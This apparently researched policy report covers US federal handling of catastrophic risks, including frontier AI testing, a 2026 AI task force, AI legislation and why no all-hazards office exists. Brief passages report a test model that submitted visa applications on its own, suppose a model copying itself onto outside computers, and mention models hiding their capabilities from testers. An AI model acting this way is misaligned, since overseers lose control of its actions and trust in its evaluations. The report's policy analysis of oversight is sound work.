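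The request would also cut $18.5 million from the National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, which is most of that center's budget. The center develops software to analyze risks that cross from one kind of infrastructure to another. Another part of the National Risk Management Center would lose more than half of its $64 million. The 2022 Act requires planners to consider several layers of infrastructure failing together, and the staff facing these cuts are among the people best placed to work out what would happen. DHS could hire contractors instead, but it would need enough experts of its own to judge the contractors' models.

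The same request includes $5 million for CISA to help compile the National Risk Register, a list of the country's main risks that Trump ordered in 2025. If Congress approved the full request, CISA would also lose about ten times that amount from the teams that analyze those risks.

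## Whether frontier AI belongs under the same coordinator

The 2022 Act lists emerging technologies alongside pandemics and supervolcanoes, but the federal government has handled frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, almost entirely apart from other catastrophic risks. By December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), a Commerce Department testing center and a presidential task force were all working on it. No federal official is responsible for catastrophic risk in general, so none of the three reported to one.

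### Who wants which arrangement

Most support for an all-hazards coordinator that covers AI comes from people who study catastrophes in general. Clarke and Eddy's *Warnings* lists AI among its seven future catastrophes, so their National Warning Office would presumably monitor it. Livermore's Catastrophic Risk Review would cover advanced AI, one of his examples of a danger that no agency is clearly responsible for. These writers were listing neglected dangers and spent little time on whether AI needs different treatment from the rest.

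People who want a separate body for AI have usually focused first on the companies that build it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would put a testing program in the Energy Department. A group led by Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, proposed an office in the Commerce Department. President Trump has also given AI its own task force.

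Under a third arrangement, a specialist body would test and perhaps regulate AI models, while a coordinator dealt with AI's effects on other risks. Proposals that set this out in full are hard to find. The closest is one option in a framework from Romney's group, in which a committee of agencies would jointly oversee frontier models.

### The testing center at Commerce

The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute at the Commerce Department in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preferred term for AI.

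Major developers have signed voluntary agreements that let the center test models before release, according to the law firm DWT (2026). The tests focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. If a model proves dangerously good at designing a nerve agent, the center can tell the company and the rest of the government, but these agreements don't let it stop the release.

The center's director resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the center as "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent head and no longer published its research.

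White House officials have meanwhile taken a larger part in running the center. In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage it jointly with the department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, adds that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported the next month that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

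Those concerns are reasonable. A tester who works for the president's advisers may find it awkward to report that a leading American model is dangerous, especially if the center no longer publishes its results. But a small unit low in the Commerce Department could easily issue a correct warning that no senior official reads.

The center can still draw on outside expertise. The company Scale AI partnered with it to produce DualChem, a set of tests to help agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

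### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, Trump gave several other agencies a role in assessing frontier models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, Kratsios and the head of CISA, among others. The decision depends on a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyber operations.

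Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also told the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. DHS, through CISA, was to help hospitals, banks and utilities get better defensive tools, though CISA's staff cuts make that harder.

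The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for new models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts this with Biden's "top-down" approach.

The order's test covers only cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology would not qualify as a covered frontier model, so the early-access arrangement would not apply to it. The Commerce center might detect the model's virology ability, since its tests cover biology. Both tests depend on the company's cooperation.

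### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, which gives it more direct access to the president than most coordinators in this field have had.

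Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, are also members (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). None of these people runs a health agency or FEMA.

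The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The work should finish around February 12, 2027. The task force also asked the president's council of outside science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and the control of models and accountability for them. The list is fairly close to a catastrophic-risk agenda, but it leaves out AI in nuclear command systems unless the advisers count that as critical infrastructure or a dual use.

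Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the companies' safety pledges, while Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, "jailbreaks" (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) and similar problems. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

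The pledges date from late September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan for self-regulation. In early December, the companies accepted dates for carrying it out:

| Date | What each company has pledged |
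|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

All of this is voluntary, and audits have no completion deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and give them very little to examine.

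The task force has no known power to order a company to do anything, but its members have powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's FTC, for example, can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might sue one that advertised an audit it had never carried out. The Pentagon can decline to buy from a company that hides incidents. Relying on members' agencies in this way resembles how the Office of Emergency Preparedness ran the 1971 wage and price freeze with other agencies' staff, and it will work only while the agencies' heads want to help. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the Cabinet factions that the group has to reconcile as "fiercely divided".

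No official text of the task force's charter is easy to find, so most accounts of it rely on announcements and press reports. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), for example, summarizes reporting in the *Wall Street Journal*. It is unclear whether the group has its own staff or budget, or who would settle its disagreements with the Commerce center. It is also unclear whether the group will continue after February, and Michael's reporting system would need someone to run it permanently.

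### What the bills would do

In April 2024 Romney, Jack Reed (a Rhode Island Democrat), Jerry Moran (a Kansas Republican) and Angus King (a Maine independent) published a framework for dealing with extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks from AI. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations that were either general-purpose or meant for work in one of those four fields. Developers would have needed a license before releasing such a model. The license might have allowed open release of a model that posed little risk but limited a riskier one to vetted customers.

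The senators listed four bodies that could hold this power: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, through which several departments review foreign purchases of American companies. Whichever Congress chose, the overseers would include AI scientists and specialists in the four dangers.

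The bill that followed, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to examine frontier models' safeguards against the same dangers. Romney and his colleagues, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced it in December 2024. The bill died when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired.

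Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation program in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has some of the world's largest computers. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would assess the risk of loss of control as well as misuse, and the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

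As introduced, the bill requires developers to take part in the tests but doesn't clearly require a model to pass them. A company could cooperate fully, get a terrible result and still release the model unless Congress had already acted on the department's plan.

On June 25, 2026, the House science committee advanced a more modest bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the Commerce center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the center harder to rename or strip of staff, though having one did not keep the pandemic office staffed.

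In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI safety bill before Congress. The draft would not require the outside evaluators who test models to have a license. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a judge might find it very hard to tell whether a danger was imminent before anyone had used the model. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

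| Proposal | Responsible body | Power over a company |
|---|---|---|
| Romney group's framework, 2024 | Interagency body, Commerce, Energy or a new agency | License releases |
| Romney group's bill, 2024 | New office at Commerce | Review safeguards |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Program at Energy | Require testing, with daily fines |
| Obernolte bill, 2026 | Existing center at Commerce | No licensing power reported |
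| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | Government and the courts | Block a model after proving imminent catastrophic risk |

None of these proposals would create a coordinator for all catastrophic risks. The interagency body comes closest, since it would include the departments that already work on pathogens and nuclear weapons. But it would review AI models, so it would have no reason to look at a flu pandemic or an asteroid.

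### AI's effect on other hazards

The strongest reason to handle AI together with other catastrophic risks is that much of the harm people fear from it would take the form of another kind of disaster. In its assessment, RAND also expected AI to worsen several other hazards. An office that handled only AI might focus on AI models and neglect cheaper ways to prevent the harm.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons. Companies that make DNA to order can also reduce this danger by checking who their customers are and whether the sequences belong to a dangerous virus.

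In an invented example, 20 people a year try to make such a virus, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success. A new AI model raises the chance to five in 1,000. Safeguards on that model return the chance to one in 1,000 for half of the 20, but the other half use a copied model without safeguards. Screening DNA orders stops 60 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, whether or not AI was involved.

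| Situation | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|
| Before the model | 0.02 |
| Model with no safeguards or screening | 0.10 |
| Model safeguards only | 0.06 |
| DNA screening only | 0.04 |
| Safeguards and screening | 0.024 |

With these figures screening does more than the safeguards, and the two together do better than either. An AI regulator could require the safeguards but would have no authority over DNA suppliers. The health department could press for screening without knowing that a new model had made it urgent. A coordinator who heard from both could tell the president and OMB that the next dollar should go to screening. (With different figures, the next dollar might belong in model safeguards.)

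An all-hazards office is supposed to be good at this kind of comparison, but the comparison requires some estimate of how much a model helps. Even with AI in the job description, the coordinator would have to get that estimate from people who test models.

Frontier AI is more closely linked to cybersecurity, because the same model can find a flaw for an attacker or for the company that needs to fix it. The Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to put defenders first. A catastrophic-risk coordinator would mainly add a focus on failures that spread between systems, which the DHS analysts facing cuts already study.

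Nuclear risk is the hardest to fit into a body that oversees AI companies. One fear is that AI would speed up warning and command systems and leave leaders less time to notice a false alarm. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon and the president make the relevant choices, so a Commerce office could license commercial models well without affecting those choices.

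### Responding to an emergency

Emergency response is another reason to connect frontier AI with the coordinator's work. Hospitals would need the same vaccines, masks and staff for a virus made with AI as for any other pandemic, and people would need food and water after a power grid failure whether or not an AI-assisted attack had caused it. A separate relief system for AI would be wasteful, and FEMA would be the obvious agency to lead much of the response.

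This is less helpful when the AI system is the continuing danger. If a model copied itself onto outside computers, officials would need to find the copies, get cloud companies to shut down accounts, and decide whether disconnecting a network would do more harm than good. FEMA has no particular ability to do these things.

A coordinator could at least get agencies to add an AI incident to the exercises they already run. The first attempt would probably be embarrassing because the agencies do not agree on who would lead, but it would be better to discover that in an exercise than during a real incident.

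### Speed and technical skill

The 2022 Act's ten-year assessment cycle is much slower than AI development. Even the drug director's annual budget process is slow by comparison. The recommendations the director sends agencies by July 1, 2026, are for the fiscal year that begins 15 months later, in October 2027, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. Trump's June order set shorter deadlines, giving agencies 30 or 60 days for most tasks.

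Even if an office set a different schedule for each hazard, reviewing volcanoes every ten years and AI every month, the AI work would tend to take over, as civil defense operations did in the White House emergency office before 1961. Every week would bring a new model or incident that the president wanted explained, and the staff member responsible for supervolcanoes would soon be helping with AI.

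The need for technical skill also favors a specialist. Judging whether a model helps with a dangerous experiment or only repeats what a textbook contains requires biologists who know which steps usually go wrong, AI researchers who can tell whether a model is hiding what it can do, and computers secure enough to hold an unreleased system. A White House coordinator with 20 or 30 staff could not do it. NASA's work on asteroids is a reasonable comparison, because the White House sets the strategy but does not operate the telescopes.

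Specialist bodies don't necessarily have the skill, however. The Commerce center is small and recently lost its director, and moving its senior officials to the White House could leave fewer people to run tests. The Energy Department has secure laboratories and long experience handling secrets, which is a good argument for putting the testing there, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would. But Commerce already has agreements with companies. Congress could let Commerce keep those agreements and pay Energy's laboratories to run the classified tests, though that would add another boundary between agencies.

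### Power over companies

A coordinator's usual tools, such as budget certification, work on government agencies. Private companies build frontier AI, mostly with their own money, so certification would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

If voluntary pledges prove insufficient, someone will need legal power to demand information, inspect a company's work or delay a release. A presidential adviser is poorly suited to hold that power. A company that loses a license needs to know which rule it broke, see the evidence and be able to appeal to a court, but an adviser works largely in private and is supposed to share the president's priorities. Companies would also suspect that licenses depended on their standing with the White House, which might sometimes be true.

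Many people oppose giving anyone the power to license or delay frontier models. The Trump administration argues that licensing would burden American companies and help foreign rivals. Licensing could also protect the largest developers, which can afford lawyers and long reviews when a small competitor cannot. The companies also usually know more about their models than the government does. These objections are serious for a broad licensing system but weaker for a narrow power to delay a model after tests have found a specific and severe danger, because few models would be affected and the delay could be short.

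The objections also aren't reasons to prefer an all-hazards coordinator to an AI body. Even if Congress rejects regulation, companies will still have to talk to someone about tests and incidents, and they would probably prefer people who understand the technology.

### A model that helps with a pathogen

Suppose in February 2027 a company tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives someone with basic laboratory training serious help in making a dangerous virus. The company had planned to release the model in three weeks, and a rival is about to release a similar model.

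Under the arrangements of December 2026, the company would decide what to do. Its new safety team would probably recommend a delay, and its outside auditor might agree. If the company had an agreement with the Commerce center, the center could repeat the test and confirm the result. The company might also tell the Super Intelligence Force, but reports of Michael's warning system mention breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and it is unclear whether a dangerous ability in an unreleased model would count. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, could call the chief executive, who would take the call seriously. Nobody would clearly have the authority to order a delay or to tell the rival to run the same test. The White House pandemic office could help with medical defenses if it had a head at the time.

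An all-hazards coordinator would first respond to the virus by calling in the health department, the intelligence agencies and the FBI, asking whether existing vaccines would work, and pressing for stricter checks on DNA orders. With the drug director's powers, the coordinator could also object if the health department ignored the danger in its next budget request. The coordinator could ask the company to wait but could not require it to.

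An AI licensing body like the one in the Romney group's framework could refuse to license the model or allow only vetted laboratories to use it. It could also demand test results from the rival on the same day. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could require tests of both models but might not be able to stop either one afterward. Neither body could order vaccines, and officials who saw their job as approving models might not think to tell the people who could.

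If there were both a regulator and a coordinator, the regulator would withhold the model and send the coordinator a description of the danger, without the details that would help someone make the virus. The coordinator would then bring in the health department and others while the model was still withheld. This design seems the best for this case, but busy or cautious officials could delay the handoff. A statute could give the regulator 24 hours to notify the coordinator and state that the regulator alone decides on the release, so that the company doesn't receive conflicting orders.

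Suppose instead that the company had already published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and that thousands of people had downloaded them. A regulator could fine the company and stop it from publishing the next version but could not retrieve the copies. Most of the useful work would then be outside AI policy, in DNA screening, disease surveillance and vaccines.

| Design | Unreleased model | Model already downloaded widely |
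|---|---|---|
| Arrangements of December 2026 | Company decides, perhaps after advice from Commerce or the task force | Agencies respond separately unless the White House brings them together |
| All-hazards coordinator | Coordinator asks the company to wait and prepares other agencies | Coordinator leads work on screening and medical defenses |
| Separate AI licensing body | Regulator refuses or restricts the license | Regulator penalizes the company and restricts later models |
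| AI regulator linked to a coordinator | Regulator holds the model and alerts the coordinator | Coordinator leads while the regulator advises on what the model can do |

Responsibility could therefore shift from the regulator to the coordinator during a single emergency. If someone stole a model's weights during the regulator's review, the regulator would lose most of its influence within hours, and the coordinator would need to already know what the model could do.

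## Why no standing body has been created

The government has never had to explain why it has no office for catastrophic risk. Congress dropped the interagency committee from S. 4488 in 2022 without giving a reason in the bill's published documents. Any explanation therefore depends partly on what happened to similar proposals. The table ranks the explanations by strength of evidence, strongest first.

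| Explanation | What the record documents | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Congress responds to the last disaster | Several bodies followed a crisis and cover mainly that hazard | A catastrophe that nobody remembers gets no office |
| Presidents resist offices imposed by law | Written objections and empty posts | Resistance weakened the 2022 bill |
| No committee or senator owns the subject | More than 90 committees and subcommittees oversee DHS; one chairman let a foresight bill die | Divided oversight stopped an all-hazards office |
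| The office isn't worth having | Written objections to earlier proposals | These objections persuaded Congress in 2022 |
| Voters reward relief and ignore prevention | County votes for president, 1988–2004 | Politicians expect the same response to an office |
| Countries neglect rare global risks | Mostly theory | The theory explains this particular gap |

### Offices for the last disaster

Presidents and Congress have created bodies for extreme risks several times, usually after a crisis.

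| Crisis | Body that followed | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Korean War, 1950 | Office of Defense Mobilization, 1950 | War production |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Department of Homeland Security, 2002 | Terrorism, with other disasters |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | NSC global health directorate | Epidemics and biological weapons |
| Repeated cyberattacks | National Cyber Director, 2021 | Cybersecurity |
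| COVID-19, from 2020 | White House pandemic office, 2022 | Pandemics and other biological threats |

The best comparison comes from December 2022. Within six days, pandemics got a standing White House office by law, while other global catastrophes got an assessment every ten years. The same Congress passed both laws and the same president signed them. An obvious difference is that a pandemic had just killed more than a million Americans. (The pandemic law also had a natural home in the Senate health committee, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

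The response to September 11 fits fairly well. DHS took in FEMA, so it was never responsible only for terrorism, but terrorism dominated its early work. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, calculated that federal spending per person on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 in the three fiscal years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three before the 2004 election. The later figure was $3.55 if it included grants to fire departments, most of which related to terrorism.

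The cyber post fits less well, because the idea for it came before anyone discovered the SolarWinds hack. But cyberattacks are common, and the commission behind the post could point to many smaller ones, which nobody can do for a supervolcano.

Disasters do not always lead to stronger offices, and Congress sometimes acts before a disaster happens. Nixon closed his emergency office after Hurricane Agnes. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids that could devastate a region, though none had ever hit an American city. But NASA already existed and wanted the work, so Congress did not have to create a new body.

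Attention also fades quickly. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern, though the two surveys asked different questions, which probably accounts for some of the drop. An earlier levee project, begun after a 1965 hurricane, was due to be finished in 1978, but that date slipped to 2008.

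### Presidents and their own advisers

Presidents have objected in writing to similar posts. George W. Bush's administration called the coordinator for weapons of mass destruction "unnecessary," and Bush never filled the post. In January 1983 Ronald Reagan refused to sign a crime bill that would have created a drug director, saying the post would add another layer of bureaucracy. Congress created that post five years later, so a president's opposition can delay an office without preventing it. Many members of Congress had heard from voters about drugs, which helped, but they are unlikely to hear from voters about asteroids.

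White House resistance could also explain the changes to S. 4488. By October 2022 the sponsors had removed every duty the bill gave the president, which is what a White House protecting its freedom to act would have wanted. But they may have been cutting anything that could slow the bill down once they attached it to the defense bill, and the public documents don't show which explanation is right.

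A president could set up a version of Clarke's National Warning Office or Livermore's review by executive order, so dislike of statutes can't be the whole explanation. More likely, presidents see little to gain. The office would take up staff and attention now, and any catastrophe it prevented would probably have happened under a later president. Its warnings could also embarrass a president who had ignored them.

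The federal staff cuts that began in 2025 make a new office harder to set up, because a coordinator would have borrowed people from the NSC staff, the pandemic office and CISA. They don't explain why no office was created in the previous two decades. A new federal coordinator also fits badly with the administration's wish to leave more disaster work to the states. Still, the White House began rebuilding its biosecurity staff in 2026, so officials may reverse some of the cuts when they become worried enough.

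### Ninety committees and no owner

The number of congressional bodies overseeing DHS depends on who is counting. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014), the department answered to 88 committees and subcommittees in 2004 and later to 92, along with 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Export Control Challenges Associated with Securing the Homeland* (2012) puts the number of committees at 108. The most recent count that is easy to find, in Good Authority's *There’s just one Department of Homeland Security* (2021), is "more than 90". (The Graham–Talent commission's much lower figure of 30 presumably left out subcommittees.)

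The Daily Signal's *Excessive Oversight Harms U.S. Homeland Security* (2014) compared this with 36 committees for the Department of Defense, whose budget was ten times as large. In fiscal year 2013, DHS officials testified at 105 hearings and gave congressional staff more than 1,650 briefings. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said four secretaries from both parties had told its former members that Congress was their "most important problem" in fighting terrorism.

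Congress created the Department of Homeland Security without reorganizing itself to match, and the 9/11 Commission urged it to simplify its oversight of the department. In a 2014 statement to the House Rules Committee, a member of Congress complained of a decade of "jurisdictional turf battles and confusion". The Atlantic Council (2020) was still calling for a single authorizing committee in each chamber.

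A bill on biological threats had to go through eight House committees, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Stopping the Chaos*. A bill for a catastrophic-risk office could easily involve as many, since it would affect health, energy, defense, science and agriculture. Each committee's leaders would have a reason to protect the agencies they oversee from the new office. None would get much credit for helping, because the office would be a small part of any one committee's work.

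Divided oversight in Congress makes a new office harder to create, but not impossible. An uninterested committee chairman let H.R. 3070, the 1983 bill for a trends office, die, though a second committee might have saved it. Congress created the cyber and pandemic posts without first reforming its committees. The Senate homeland security committee also approved S. 4488 by voice vote with the interagency committee still in the bill.

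The subject's best-placed supporters have also left the Senate or are leaving. Rob Portman, the lead sponsor of S. 4488, left on January 3, 2023, 11 days after the 2022 Act became law. Mitt Romney, who led the Senate group on extreme risks from AI, retired two years later. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the homeland security committee, announced in January 2025 that he would not run again, so he leaves in January 2027. Democrats take control of the Senate that month, and he would have been well placed to lead the committee again.

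Portman and Peters were both still in the Senate when they agreed to the weaker text in 2022, so these departures don't explain that outcome. Peters then chaired the committee for another two years without Congress creating an office. Losing all three leaves any new bill without an experienced sponsor, and few senators have an obvious reason to volunteer, since no state has an industry that depends on preparing for human extinction the way farming depends on crop insurance.

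### What voters reward

Political scientists have studied the closely related question of whether voters reward a president for preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra compared results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in the 3,141 counties and similar areas of the United States, excluding Alaska. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness.

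For each county, they tried to predict the share of the vote that went to the president's party. In simplified form, their model was:

Vote share = *a* × relief + *b* × preparedness + *c* × damage + *d* × previous vote share + county and year effects

The county effects control for lasting differences between counties, such as Florida's hurricanes, and the year effects control for national conditions, such as a recession. The study measured both relief and preparedness spending as the natural logarithm of one plus the dollars spent per person in the three years before the election.

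Their main estimate of *a* was 0.454, so raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gains the president's party 0.77 percentage points (0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2)). At that rate, one extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief. They found no statistically significant effect for preparedness.

They also estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness over two four-year election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. They put the benefit at about $15 per dollar spent when they counted later years too, assuming a 4 percent interest rate and projects that lose 6 percent of their value each year. This is an average, and the next project would probably do less good if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones.

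Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. They called voters "myopic", but this result doesn't show that voters simply forget. Voters responded only to relief paid directly to people and businesses, not to relief for shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending goes to shared needs, so voters may not notice who paid for it.

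The study has limits. Counties that had supported the president's party also got more relief, although the model controls for previous votes. The estimates for Senate elections were too imprecise to be useful, which matters because Congress would have to pass the law. Election results also can't show whether voters dislike prevention or just don't hear about it.

In Gailmard and Patty's mathematical model (*Preventing Prevention*, 2019), voters are fully rational and know the government spends too little on prevention. They would still punish an incumbent who spent more, because they can't tell whether the incumbent is spending to protect them or for some worse reason. If the model is right, better public education about disasters wouldn't be enough. Voters would also need some way to check that prevention money was well spent.

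The biggest challenge comes from *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and asked which kind of disaster spending the government should put first. Of those surveyed, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

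Their respondents also judged hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for either disaster prevention or relief. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. Gilens and colleagues found some support for this in real elections. Between 1990 and 2022, legislatures put 11 statewide measures on disaster prevention to voters in general elections. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of legislature-referred measures on all subjects over a similar period.

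Both studies could be right. People may support prevention when a survey or ballot tells them about it but rarely hear of it otherwise, since television crews film food deliveries after a flood and not the levee repairs that prevent one. Politicians may also misjudge their voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, by Gilens and colleagues, cites Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) as showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials can expect little backlash if a project has bipartisan support and they explain why it is needed.

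None of this research covered human extinction or a White House office. Most voters would never learn that an office with 20 staff existed, because it would cost so little, so fear of voters is unlikely to have blocked one. Voters are more of an obstacle because they give politicians so little reason to want an office. Local projects might give them more reason. In the late 1990s FEMA gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters. The Democratic vote held up about 1.9 percentage points better in those counties in 2000 than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain it.

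### The tragedy of the uncommons

In a "tragedy of the commons", people overuse something they share, such as a fishery, because each gains from taking more while everyone bears the loss. The damage usually builds up slowly, so communities have time to agree on limits as catches shrink and prices rise.

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, used the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" for a different problem in a 2005 review of Posner's *Catastrophe*. An asteroid or an engineered plague may give no such signals, and there may be nobody left to learn from the first mistake. In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), Wiener developed the idea and gave several reasons for the neglect. People find it hard to worry about something they can't remember happening, which he calls the unavailability heuristic. They also become numb to very large numbers of deaths. And the threat of punishment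 afterward is weak, since a true catastrophe could destroy the courts and voters who would impose it.

Wiener points out that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public often worries more about dangers people have experienced. A government that responds mainly to public concern will therefore tend to do too little about rare catastrophes, even if its officials are competent.

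Prevention is also a global public good, so every country benefits whether or not it helped to pay. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research center at Oxford, argued that individual nations tend to spend too little for this reason. Suppose a $1 billion program would prevent $10 billion of expected losses worldwide. About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, so if the losses were spread evenly, the American share would be only $400 million. Funding the program alone would cost the United States more than it could expect to save, even though the worldwide benefit would be ten times the cost.

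That calculation probably understates the American interest. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output, so its share of the economic losses might be nearer $2.5 billion, and few other countries have as good a reason to pay for such a program alone.

These theories help explain low spending on prevention in general. They don't explain why Congress set up a search program for asteroids, one of the rarest dangers, but no similar program for more likely catastrophes. They also apply to every country and every decade, so they do little to explain why Congress accepted an assessment in 2022 but not a committee.

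### The case that no new body is needed

Congress may also have been right not to create a standing body. Existing agencies handle some catastrophic risks well, notably asteroids and space weather. Where their programs have fallen short, the reason has often been a lack of money. A coordinator with no budget would not have paid for the telescope that NASA delayed, and money spent on the coordinator's staff could have gone to telescopes or vaccines instead.

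Supporters usually reply that agencies do well when a hazard clearly belongs to one of them, as asteroids belong to NASA, but that no agency is responsible for some hazards. This is a good reply, but it may justify less than supporters want, since an existing official, perhaps at OMB, could check once a year for unassigned hazards.

A coordinator could also duplicate existing work. The White House already has a drug director, a cyber director, a legally separate pandemic office, the NSC staff and a task force on AI. Another office would request data from the same agencies and meetings with the same deputy secretaries. If it disagreed with the cyber director about a power-grid attack, agencies might delay acting until the dispute was settled. A statute could reduce the overlap by limiting the office to hazards without a lead agency, which would make it weaker, or by folding some of the existing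 posts into it, which would threaten the people who hold them.

The third objection is that the probabilities are too uncertain to guide spending. RAND encountered this problem when assessing both nuclear war and AI. Wiener adds that people can imagine more disasters as they consider smaller probabilities, until there are far too many to rank.

Posner's cost-benefit arithmetic settles little about whether to create an office. Posner assumed that extinction would cost 12 billion lives, half of them in future generations, and valued each at only $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. An office costing $10 million a year would then pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of extinction by one in 60 million. Wiener notes that the 6 billion people then alive would be worth $42 quadrillion at the $7 million per life that US agencies used for health rules. At that value, the office would need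 to cut the annual chance by only about one in 4 billion to pay for itself.

Nobody could tell whether an office had achieved either reduction in risk. The same calculation would also justify a thousand such offices if each were credited with an equally tiny benefit. A skeptic in Congress could reasonably ask for better evidence.

But a decision to spend nothing also depends on a guess about the probability. Wiener, like the National Research Council's reviewers, favors measures that reduce several risks together, which would let budget officials avoid relying on the most doubtful estimates. Backup power for water pumps would be one such measure.

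Wiener also warns that trying to prevent one catastrophe can cause another. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. An office praised only for taking action might overlook such dangers. But a body that studied all the hazards would be more likely to notice them than one responsible for asteroids alone.

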